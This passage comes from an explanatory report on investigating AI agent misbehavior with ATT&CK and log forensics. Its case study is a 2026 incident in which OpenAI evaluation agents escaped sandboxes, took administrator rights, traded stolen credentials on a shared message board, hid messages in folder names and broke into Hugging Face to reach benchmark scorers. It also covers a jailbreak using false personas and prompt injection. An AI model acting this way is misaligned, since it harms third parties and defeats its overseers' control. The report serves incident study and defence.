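# Reconstructing AI agent misbehavior with attack taxonomies and log forensics

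## Attack taxonomies, digital forensics and agent records

Security teams investigate computer break-ins using digital forensics and attack taxonomies. Digital forensics is the collection and analysis of data from computers and networks by methods that keep the data intact and let others check the findings. An attack taxonomy is a shared vocabulary for what intruders do, so that two analysts who each find a stolen password can classify the theft the same way. Practitioners developed both with human intruders in mind and now have to apply them to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop and that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

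Such a case raises three questions. Can investigators reconstruct the conduct, meaning establish which actions the agent took, in what order and on what evidence? Can they classify it in terms that other investigators would also choose? Can they learn something by comparing it with other incidents, including those with human intruders? An error in the reconstruction carries over into the classification and the comparison, because both rely on it.

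### The structure of ATT&CK

The most widely used taxonomy is ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), which MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, publishes for free. It grew out of exercises in which one MITRE team imitated known intruders on a heavily monitored part of its network while another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common list of what intruders do. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, date the first model to September 2013 and the public release to May 2015, when it had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

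MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the catalog's four levels. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as getting credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity). A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of it. A procedure is what a particular intruder did with particular tools, and it can involve several techniques at once. Tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them.

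MITRE now lists 15 tactics for company networks and cloud systems. Reconnaissance (gathering information) and Resource Development (setting up the means for an operation) are preparation. Initial Access is getting into the network, Execution is running malicious code, and Persistence is keeping that access. Privilege Escalation is gaining higher permissions, Credential Access is stealing account names and passwords, Discovery is learning what the environment contains, and Lateral Movement is going from one machine to others. Stealth is hiding, and Defense Impairment is breaking security tools. Collection is gathering the data of interest, and Exfiltration is taking it out. Command and Control is communicating with compromised machines, and Impact is manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data.

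The entry for passwords left lying in files, from MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), has the usual layout.

| Line | Content | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Unsecured Credentials: Credentials In Files | Technique before the colon, sub-technique after it |
| ID | T1552.001 | T1552 is the technique, .001 the sub-technique |
| Tactic | Credential Access (TA0006) | The aim that the behavior serves |
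| Description | Searching local drives and shared folders for files that hold credentials | Includes users' own notes, configuration files and source code |
| Platforms | Containers, IaaS, Linux, Windows, macOS | Where the behavior can occur; IaaS is rented cloud infrastructure |
| Version | 1.3, last modified 11 September 2026 | The first digit changes when the scope does, the second for smaller edits |
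| Procedure examples | More than 40 | Real cases, with IDs that start with G for a group, S for software or C for a campaign |
| Mitigations | Audits, password policies, file permissions, user training | Ways to prevent the behavior |
| Detection | Five analytics, by platform | Most pair the reading of a credential file with a later step, such as a login |
| References | 82 sources | The evidence behind the examples |

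One of the procedure examples is campaign C0062, in which the intruders used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extract authentication certificates from configuration files. Another AI-assisted campaign, a breach of Mexican government systems, appears in the parent entry, also titled *Unsecured Credentials* (2020). That example records only that the adversary had Claude Code search for credentials. Under the rule Strom and colleagues give, analysts assign a sub-technique when the source is specific enough and the technique when it is not. The two campaigns may therefore carry different labels because one report had more detail, and the intruders may have done much the same thing.

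### How entries get in, and how they change

MITRE adds to the catalog mainly from public reports of real intrusions. It also accepts published research by people who attack systems to test them, because intruders tend to copy it. MITRE's analysts ask which tactic a new behavior serves, how closely it resembles existing techniques, and whether defenders would detect or block it differently. They then create a new technique or sub-technique, or extend an existing entry. For example, MITRE lists process injection, in which an intruder hides code inside a legitimate running program, as its own technique, but includes SQL injection, an attack on databases through badly secured web pages, in the existing technique of exploiting a public-facing application.

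The catalog therefore has the same gaps as public reporting. Most incidents never become public, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge, so the number of examples under a technique is a poor measure of how often intruders use it. Classification also comes late. When the SolarWinds espionage campaign became public in December 2020, intruders had been inside victims' networks for about 14 months. Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, point out that the victims had the raw traces in their logs all that time, but analysts listed the techniques only after correlating several companies' reports by hand.

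MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, so a reader who compares studies has to check which version each one used. The current release in late 2026 is version 20, of 13 October, which has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used version 18, which had 14 tactics, to sort the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The most common tactic was Defense Evasion, found in 84.4% of the accounts. Version 19 split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, so software that matches tactics by number would treat the narrower category as the old one.

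An ATT&CK label also does not prove that an action was malicious or identify who did it. Looking up a computer's network settings has an entry because intruders do it, but administrators do it every day too. The same act can fall under different tactics depending on its purpose. Strom and colleagues put deleting files to avoid detection under one tactic and deleting them to do damage under another. Lupinacci and colleagues argue more generally that an action seen in isolation is ambiguous, and that analysts need the surrounding sequence to label it. Many groups use the same techniques, so Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an intrusion based on techniques alone.

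MITRE also maintains a companion catalog, ATLAS, which covers the tactics and techniques adversaries use against AI systems, along with mitigations (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

### How a forensic investigation proceeds

The labels are only as accurate as the account of events they are based on, which forensics produces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the standard forensic procedure in *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), which divides it into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Investigators preserve the data throughout, because altering it during collection would damage the only evidence they have.

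Suppose a company suspects that someone read a password file on one of its servers. Investigators first identify where traces might be, such as the server's disk, its memory and network logs. They label and copy that data, and work on the copies. They commonly compute a hash, a short string that changes if a single bit of the data does, and compare it again later to check that the data hasn't changed. In the examination phase, they use software and their own reading to extract the relevant data from the routine entries. In the analysis phase, they work out whether the extracted data can establish that someone opened the file, from which account, and whether anyone used the password afterwards. The report covers their findings, tools and methods, and any further steps needed, such as examining another data source or fixing a weakness.

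The chain of custody is the record of who collected a piece of evidence, who has held it since, and what they did with it. Kent and colleagues make a strict chain of custody part of their definition of digital forensics. It lets outsiders trust evidence that has been held by people with a stake in the outcome. This matters especially for agents, because when one misbehaves, the company that ran it usually holds most of the evidence about the company's own conduct.

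Volatile evidence is data that disappears when a machine shuts down or a program ends, such as memory contents, the list of running programs and open network connections. Investigators have to decide quickly whether to capture it, since switching the machine off, the obvious emergency measure, destroys it. Investigators also combine events from many sources into a single ordered list, called a timeline. Sorting by recorded time is not enough, because clocks on different machines differ, some logs record when an event began and others when it ended, and a file's timestamp may reflect only the latest change.

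Kent and colleagues wrote their guide for organizations responding to incidents, and they warn readers not to base criminal investigations on it. They wrote it before most companies moved their systems to rented cloud servers. NIST's *Incident Response* page now points to newer documents on cloud forensics and on preserving digital evidence.

### What an agent run leaves behind

An agent run begins when a person or a program gives a task to the harness, the code and tooling around the model, which Guru and colleagues call scaffolding. The harness passes the model its instructions and a description of the tools it may use. The model writes its reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a page or use a service. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the harness executes the call, usually inside a sandbox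 (an isolated computer environment), and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools or the run reaches its time or cost limit.

If logging is switched on, each part of this arrangement leaves its own record.

| Part | Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chain of thought and tool requests | What the model wrote before it acted |
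| Harness | Instructions, tool calls, results, errors and times | What the agent asked for and what came back |
| Sandbox | Operating-system logs of programs, files and connections | What the commands did on the machine |
| Developer's network and cloud services | Traffic, login and administration logs | Where the agent's connections went |
| The system that the agent entered | Server, login and database logs | What arrived there and what it touched |

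The first four are lab-side records, which the developer running the agent holds, and the last is the target-side record. A run's transcript consists of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, in order. It has no real counterpart in a case against a human intruder, whose notes sometimes survive but rarely give the reasoning before each action.

The transcript alone is still not enough, because a single tool call can start a script that opens hundreds of files. The transcript then holds the script and whatever it printed, but the individual file accesses appear only in the operating system's logs. Lupinacci and colleagues collected such logs from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The logs give each event's time, user and program, and the program that started it, so they could reconstruct which process read which file and opened which connection. They note that kernel-level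 records are harder for intruders to evade or manipulate than the logs of ordinary programs. However, those records don't include the instruction that led to the events. Developers also commonly delete a sandbox when its run ends, so much of what a forensic examiner would want from the machine is volatile in practice, even the parts on disk.

### Three kinds of case

News reports use the term "AI attacks" for different kinds of cases that an investigator needs to tell apart. In one kind, a person uses an agent to attack. Campaign C0062 is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made it public. According to MITRE, human operators, probably linked to China, used Claude Code against about 30 organizations in September 2025. They split the attack into small tasks and gave the model false personas so that it would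 cooperate. The agents did most of the work with little human involvement, but MITRE describes the human operators as the adversary and Claude Code as their tool. Its page for the campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, one of which is obtaining AI.

In other cases, an outsider hijacks an agent that someone else is running for a legitimate purpose. The outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The adversary is still human but never touches the harness, and the agent's user is a victim too.

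The remaining kind, and the main subject here, is an agent that exceeds its instructions by itself. Somebody gives it a permissible task, nobody plants anything, and the agent enters a system or takes a resource without permission. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is an example. Existing guidance barely covers such cases. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of NIST slides on revising the agency's incident guidance, lists AI's possible roles in an incident as victim or target, deceiver, and force-multiplier for an attacker or a defender. An agent that acts on no attacker's behalf fits none of these roles well. It also fits poorly in ATT&CK, which Strom and colleagues describe as focused on external adversaries. MITRE words every ATT&CK tactic as something "the adversary is trying to" do.

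All three can look alike from the target's side. A server log that records the reading of a password file and a login a minute later is compatible with any of them. The difference is mostly in where the unauthorized aim first appears in the lab-side records. If a person directed the attack, the aim should appear in the operator's instructions, though perhaps in disguise, as in C0062. If someone hijacked the agent, it should appear in a tool result the agent had just read. If it is in neither place and first appears in the agent's own reasoning or actions, the agent probably went beyond its instructions by itself.

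Some cases will be hard to sort this way. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and unintentionally creates a working, self-spreading attack program. An operator who tells an agent to pass a test by whatever means it can find has neither ordered nor ruled out a break-in. Investigators then need the exact wording of the instructions, which the target's logs will almost never contain.

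## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, investigators have the agents' instructions. OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agent has to attack a target program and capture a secret string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of an outside investigation, the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified weakness and warned that any other route would fail. They did not authorize an attack on another company. However, most of the agents joined the attack after reading messages from other agents, and may have taken some of those messages as instructions.

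### An evaluation with reduced safeguards and impossible tasks

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. It also left out the standing instructions it gives its coding agents to stay within bounds, and it let some agents reason for far longer than it allows for customers.

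OpenAI relied on sandboxes to contain the agents, which had no direct internet access. An internal repository, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI hosted, stood between the agents and the internet and supplied their software packages. Many runs shared that repository and even the same login, so agents could leave things there for one another.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in any of OpenAI's attempts. Those 198 are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended weakness. That is more than the 22% that no model has solved, so either the estimate is too high or some models found correct answers by another route. Either way, an agent that had an impossible task and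 a large budget, and had been trained to persist, had little left to try except cheating.

The agents ran on two models. One was the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. A small number of staff used it for research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, though here it ran with reduced safeguards.

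### From the first messages to the restart

The misbehavior began two months earlier, during training. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not reach. It tried to attack the package repository to get internet access. The attempt failed but left a file in the repository. On May 12 another agent, which lacked a file for its own task, wrote a note in the repository asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, turning the repository into a message board.

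By May 26 agents had made the repository fetch material from the internet for them, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed board activity and forbidden internet access at around the same time, but OpenAI's report mentions no response. Agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts. On May 13 one searched the site for a missing file using a login token that somebody had exposed online, and on May 26 others used such tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July intrusion.

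On June 11 OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that could read what earlier agents had left in the repository. The date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology that the software developer Simon Willison compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI says both the board and the unintended internet access were available while this internal research model trained. Its reviews of that training also found that agents sometimes earned reward for probing their surroundings, which would have encouraged more probing.

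On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because something inside the research network was scanning other machines for open services. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and recognized that its agents were using the repository as a message board and as a relay to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

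The run went on for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the repository late on July 4 and made it unavailable. While restoring it, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with software the agents had installed. They took the repository offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they were running a rebuilt version with the known flaw blocked, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

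OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board. The June 27 responders had identified it more than a week before the restart, so the finding evidently had not reached them. The repairs dealt with a login and a software flaw but left in place a large group of agents with impossible tasks, a shared repository and a model with experience of using the repository.

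### July 8 to July 13

Agents reached the public internet again within six minutes of midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC). That afternoon they also found a new way to exchange messages, by writing them into folder names in the repository. The main message board dates from about 23:00. Wijk and colleagues traced it to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same storage, and asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

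On July 9 agents broke out of their containers, the innermost layer of the sandbox, and got around the network controls. They also took over an application hosting CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, which a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running on the open internet with no login required. Modal's own platform stayed intact, according to OpenAI. The agents now had a machine outside OpenAI that they could use to search the internet, store tools and later launch attacks.

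At 09:41 on July 10, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues count two. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

At 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files by having it process a malicious dataset. The files included credentials for the company's production systems, which run its live service, and these were on the message board within half an hour. Other agents reproduced the method, and hundreds stopped their other work to join. Shortly after 16:00 another agent got a server to execute its commands. By that evening the agents had a control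 program on several servers and were sending it orders through a public Hugging Face dataset. Around midnight they obtained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines managed as one.

Ordinary mistakes aided the intrusion. A stolen credential opened several internal clusters at once, and a configuration error had given it far more rights than it needed, according to Hugging Face's own timeline as summarized in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article by the IT company noze.

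On July 12 the agents spread to connected clusters, collected more passwords and keys, and read private data. They downloaded a 731 MB private file belonging to CyberGym and used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's internal network. According to OpenAI, they had gone from running commands on one server to controlling machines in several clusters in under 13 hours. Many of the agents were no longer active by then. At around 01:30, a large fraction of those on the board had stopped simultaneously, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that point.

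In the first hour of July 13, the remaining agents copied private source code. They also changed one private code repository and proposed adding the change to the product. The proposal triggered an automatic test on Hugging Face's systems, but nobody accepted it. Hugging Face then revoked the agents' credentials, cut off their network access and had Modal shut them out of the CyberGym application. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14. Some agents did not recognize the lockout as deliberate. One attributed it to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

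Despite that access, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to a summary of Hugging Face's timeline reprinted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets. It concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues believe they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

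The published figures for the size of the intrusion count different things.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym after the restart | At least tens of thousands | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that used the main message board by July 13 | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
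| Messages and files they sent on the board | Over 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Models behind the agents in the attack | About 95% internal research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Wijk and colleagues |
| Hugging Face production workers (programs that process datasets) on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Intruder actions that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 | Schneier |

Only a small fraction of the agents that OpenAI launched found the board. Of the 533 agents active on it once the attack had started, over 90% took part. The 17,600 actions are a minimum because they include only what Hugging Face could recover, largely from logs on the hijacked CyberGym machine. By noze's breakdown, 7,677 of them (44%) were from July 11. Hugging Face's summary uses the singular "the agent" throughout. Hundreds of agents working through one outside machine could look like a single intruder to the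 target.

### How two investigations turned out to be one

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the intrusion, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time, according to noze. The company eventually detected the break-in with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts.

The intrusion became public on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, and that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open model without restrictions, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell from the logs that the intruder was an AI agent, but not whose agent it was. In the disclosure, the company assumed that an attacker had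 chosen a model for the job, and did not consider that an evaluation might have gone out of control.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

A separate series of break-ins on OpenAI's own systems alerted the company. On July 13, while losing access to Hugging Face, agents had again gained administrator rights over the package repository through another unknown flaw. On July 19, agents in a new evaluation run found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used them to regain those rights. These agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. That day, agents also used a publicly known operating system flaw to take over the machine running their container. They then gained administrator control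 of the surrounding cluster and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service.

At 12:03, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. At 17:34, an agent had captured a flag by developing a working exploit, as the evaluation asked.

OpenAI says these attacks on its own cluster played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and it saw no connection between them until a cleanup job revealed one. The agents had been storing material in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, responders preserved files from that account, including Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in, and that its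 investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's package repository and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

This is strong evidence because two organizations gathered it separately and it matched on the credentials, the network name and the storage account. But it came late, a week after the agents' last recovered action at Hugging Face and more than three weeks after the alert of June 27. Neither company had identified the source from its own records, although Hugging Face had OpenAI's network name somewhere in its evidence and OpenAI had transcripts in which agents discussed the attack at length. The companies connected these records only through a routine request about passwords.

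### Who wrote the three accounts

Three detailed accounts followed. Hugging Face published the first, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on July 27. noze credits it to Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira, Christophe Rannou and a colleague who signs as raphael g, with more than 130 other signatories. They had the company's own logs and the agent logs they had retrieved from the hijacked CyberGym machine while fighting off the intrusion, but not OpenAI's transcripts. As the victim, Hugging Face has reasons to present its defenses well, but the account includes embarrassing details such as the missed signals and the badly configured credential.

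OpenAI took longer. On July 24, after other technology executives had demanded more information, it promised a technical report and said that outside advisers and a board committee were involved in the review, according to Fortune (2026). It gave the Black Hat talk in early August and published the report on August 26. OpenAI had by far the widest access to evidence, including the transcripts, the contents of the message board and the logs of its own network and cloud systems, but it also had the most at stake. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, which was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, to check key findings, but did not say in the report which ones. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response.

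The third account, also from August 26, is the outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them fragments of files.

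Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They could request data but could not search the company's systems or run the internal research model. OpenAI selected the first transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. After the investigators pointed out in their drafts that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI cooperated by inviting them back and supplying a much fuller set. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, their report would have relied on the first set alone.

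OpenAI could also redact anything in the report that was not already public, except the broad scope and terms of the investigators' work. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The noted removals include some details of how OpenAI trained and used the internal research model, which matter for explaining why it behaved as it did. OpenAI commented on drafts too, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

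METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. In a footnote, the investigators write that METR's work requires good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They say these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

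The two August reports are not independent confirmation of each other, because both rest on OpenAI's records and OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. The break-in itself has better support, because Hugging Face collected its evidence separately and published a month earlier. OpenAI is the only public source for the messages in May, the decision to let the evaluation continue on June 27 and the events of July 19. The outside investigators could not examine May or July 19, and their agreed questions did not cover how OpenAI handled its alerts.

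## How agents' traces differ from those of human intruders

Hugging Face could tell from its logs that the intruder was an AI agent system before it knew whose it was. The clues were the number of actions, the way they repeated and the short-lived machines they came from. Such traces make some parts of an investigation harder and others easier. Methods built for human intruders are designed for a few people who remember what they did the day before, work from some kind of base and seldom write down their reasons.

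### Volume and repetition

The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. On July 11, the busiest day in noze's breakdown, they averaged one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune, explains that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster, which leaves defenders with more evidence to interpret.

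The individual agents were not necessarily fast. The roughly 700 that took part averaged about 25 recovered actions each. That average is rough, but it suggests that most of the volume came from the number of agents. The attack as a whole was not clearly faster than an attack by a good human team. About eleven and a half hours passed between the first disclosure of internal files and the first commands on a server, although hundreds of agents had joined by midday.

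An investigator can usually read a human intruder's failed attempts one by one to learn what the intruder knew. The agent that broke into Hugging Face made too many for that, so the company grouped the agent's actions into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary that Schneier reprints. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face also described separating real impact from "decoy activity", a term that implies the intruder meant to distract the defenders. Wijk and colleagues later found very little reasoning about deceiving people, so many of the supposed decoys were probably failed attempts.

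The same step also appeared repeatedly. After one agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose files, agents in separate evaluation runs reproduced the technique, according to OpenAI. When human intruders return to their first step, an investigator may suspect that they have lost access, but here it could mean that another agent had just joined. Hundreds of agents were at different stages at the same time, so the usual account of an intrusion, as a single sequence from entry to theft, does not describe this one well.

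Repeated behavior is also weak evidence that agents were in contact. If two human intruders share an odd habit, they may have trained together or shared information, but two copies of one model can have the same idea independently. On July 9 an agent set up a personal mailbox on the message board, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent set one up for its own reasons, apparently without having seen the first, and this time the idea spread. Wijk and colleagues could tell whether an agent had invented an idea or copied it only because they had the transcripts. The agents sometimes got this wrong. The one that started the main board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, when most had probably found its messages.

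### Temporary machines and other people's services

Human intruders often work from a server they control, and an examiner who finds it can learn a lot from the tools on its disk. In the AI agent intrusion that Hugging Face described on July 16, thousands of actions came instead from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", and the control channel moved between public services. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), an IT company's summary of the timeline, adds that the agents rebuilt their tools in each sandbox and kept nothing permanent on disk. An examiner who seized one of these sandboxes would therefore learn little about the others.

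The intrusion had one stable base, the hijacked CyberGym application on Modal. Hugging Face retrieved logs there, and without them it would have seen the effects on its own servers but far fewer of the commands that caused them.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study from September 25, 2026, draws on public traces alone. Three of its authors, who run a startup called Parse, learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found fragments of the agents' scripts stored in links on a public link-shortening service that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled. They reassembled over 80,000 payloads (scripts and other material the agents had sent). Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings and said they duplicated payloads it already had, but it had not known about this list of links.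 The links had been open to anyone for more than two months. Outsiders can check this evidence unusually easily, but nobody had preserved it, and the service could have deleted it at any time.

The timing of activity can also mislead investigators. They sometimes infer a human intruder's time zone from working hours, or take a sudden lull as a sign that the intruder has noticed the defenders. In noze's breakdown, activity halved between July 11 and July 12, to 3,892 actions, and then fell to 1,130. Hugging Face did not shut the agents out until July 13. Much of the earlier drop probably occurred because many runs ended at the same time on OpenAI's side, which Hugging Face could not see.

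### What counts as one actor

There are at least four reasonable answers to who broke into Hugging Face. One is a particular run, such as the agent that first got a server to execute its commands. Another is the internal research model, which powered most of the attacking agents. A third is the harness. On July 16, Hugging Face could determine only that the intruder seemed to use one designed for security research. The fourth is OpenAI, which started the runs.

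Reconstructing an incident requires looking at individual runs, because only a run has a transcript and a sequence of actions. But stopping a run achieves very little, since another can take over its work. On the morning of July 9, an agent that Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and PHASEONE[big] went on to direct hundreds of agents. In a sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. A human gang loses its organizer's knowledge when it loses the organizer, but these agents kept that knowledge in a file that any copy could read.

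The names on the board are poor evidence of identity because agents chose their own, and nothing stopped one from using another's. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as someone else and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and together sent 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the traffic. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

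The model is the right unit for deciding what to retrain, but investigators can't easily identify it from outside. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) got one model to imitate five known attacker groups, so techniques are a poor guide to who is behind an attack. Even with OpenAI's records, it isn't always clear which model did what. OpenAI reports that agents running on either of the two models executed code on Hugging Face's servers, but doesn't give a figure for each.

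Legal and moral responsibility seems to lie with OpenAI. Immersive Labs' *The robot did it* objects to calling the attack fully autonomous, because people chose the target, wrote the objective and switched off the safety classifiers. That is true of the evaluation, but the target they chose was a set of test programs, not Hugging Face. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988 that was also an escaped experiment. A prosecutor would have to show what people at OpenAI knew or intended, and transcripts of the agents' intentions do not establish that.

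### Readable coordination and limited stealth

The agents coordinated in something close to English. Between July 7 and July 13, Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 that asked questions or made requests, and 3,800 that assigned work or told others to wait or stop. Investigators of human groups seldom get a record like this unless someone leaks the group's chats.

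The messages also record attacks that the agents considered but did not carry out, which no log at Hugging Face could have shown. One agent found email credentials on the hijacked machine and considered writing to the researcher who owned a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first obeyed. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and later found the way to make a server disclose files.

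However, the board was a lab-side record, and it was hard to read. Most of its entries were pieces of files, and the rest were so terse and full of private shorthand that Wijk and colleagues often could not interpret a message without the surrounding transcripts.

The agents made only patchy efforts to hide their activity from Hugging Face. Sophos, a security company, calls the attack loud and says existing detections caught it, though only after Hugging Face had missed earlier warnings. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* contrasts stealthy human intruders with "rapid, noisy AI agents". Wijk and colleagues found a similar pattern in the agents' reasoning, which often dealt with getting past automated checks but rarely with avoiding people's attention. In the clearest exceptions, both small, one agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding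 title and another picked a stolen account that looked established.

"Little stealth" fairly describes the general pattern in agents' traces, but not every agent. Swarm traces reports that agents tried to delete evidence of their work and used hundreds of encoding formats, some of them layered and encrypted. In a human intruder, this would suggest an attempt to hide from investigators, but an agent may just need to get its next message through. In one transcript, an agent disguised a stolen credential because a scanner had rejected the upload that contained it. Some of the encryption also protected little, because the key was in the agents' own logs, according to Intelliway. Deleting evidence is harder to explain as a way to get messages through. Wijk and colleagues also allow that their searches may have missed stronger cases.

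Agents also make mistakes that a human investigator might not expect. Some left scripts that were meant to report when the scorer ran, then triggered the scripts themselves and had to correct the false reports on the board. Others predicted when their containers would reset, on almost no evidence, and were wrong. An agent's claim of success is therefore a lead to check against system logs. The most consequential mistake was about the scorer, and it helps explain the agents' motive.

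### Three accounts of the motive

Investigators normally infer a human intruder's purpose from what the intruder took. Hugging Face did the same with the agents and concluded, "as far as we were able to infer", that they were trying to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks. The inference was reasonable because the customer datasets the agents reached all seemed connected to hacking benchmarks.

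OpenAI's report describes a broader search, in which the agents were looking for anything that would help them pass. Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, and on July 8 some had already asked the board for public material of that kind.

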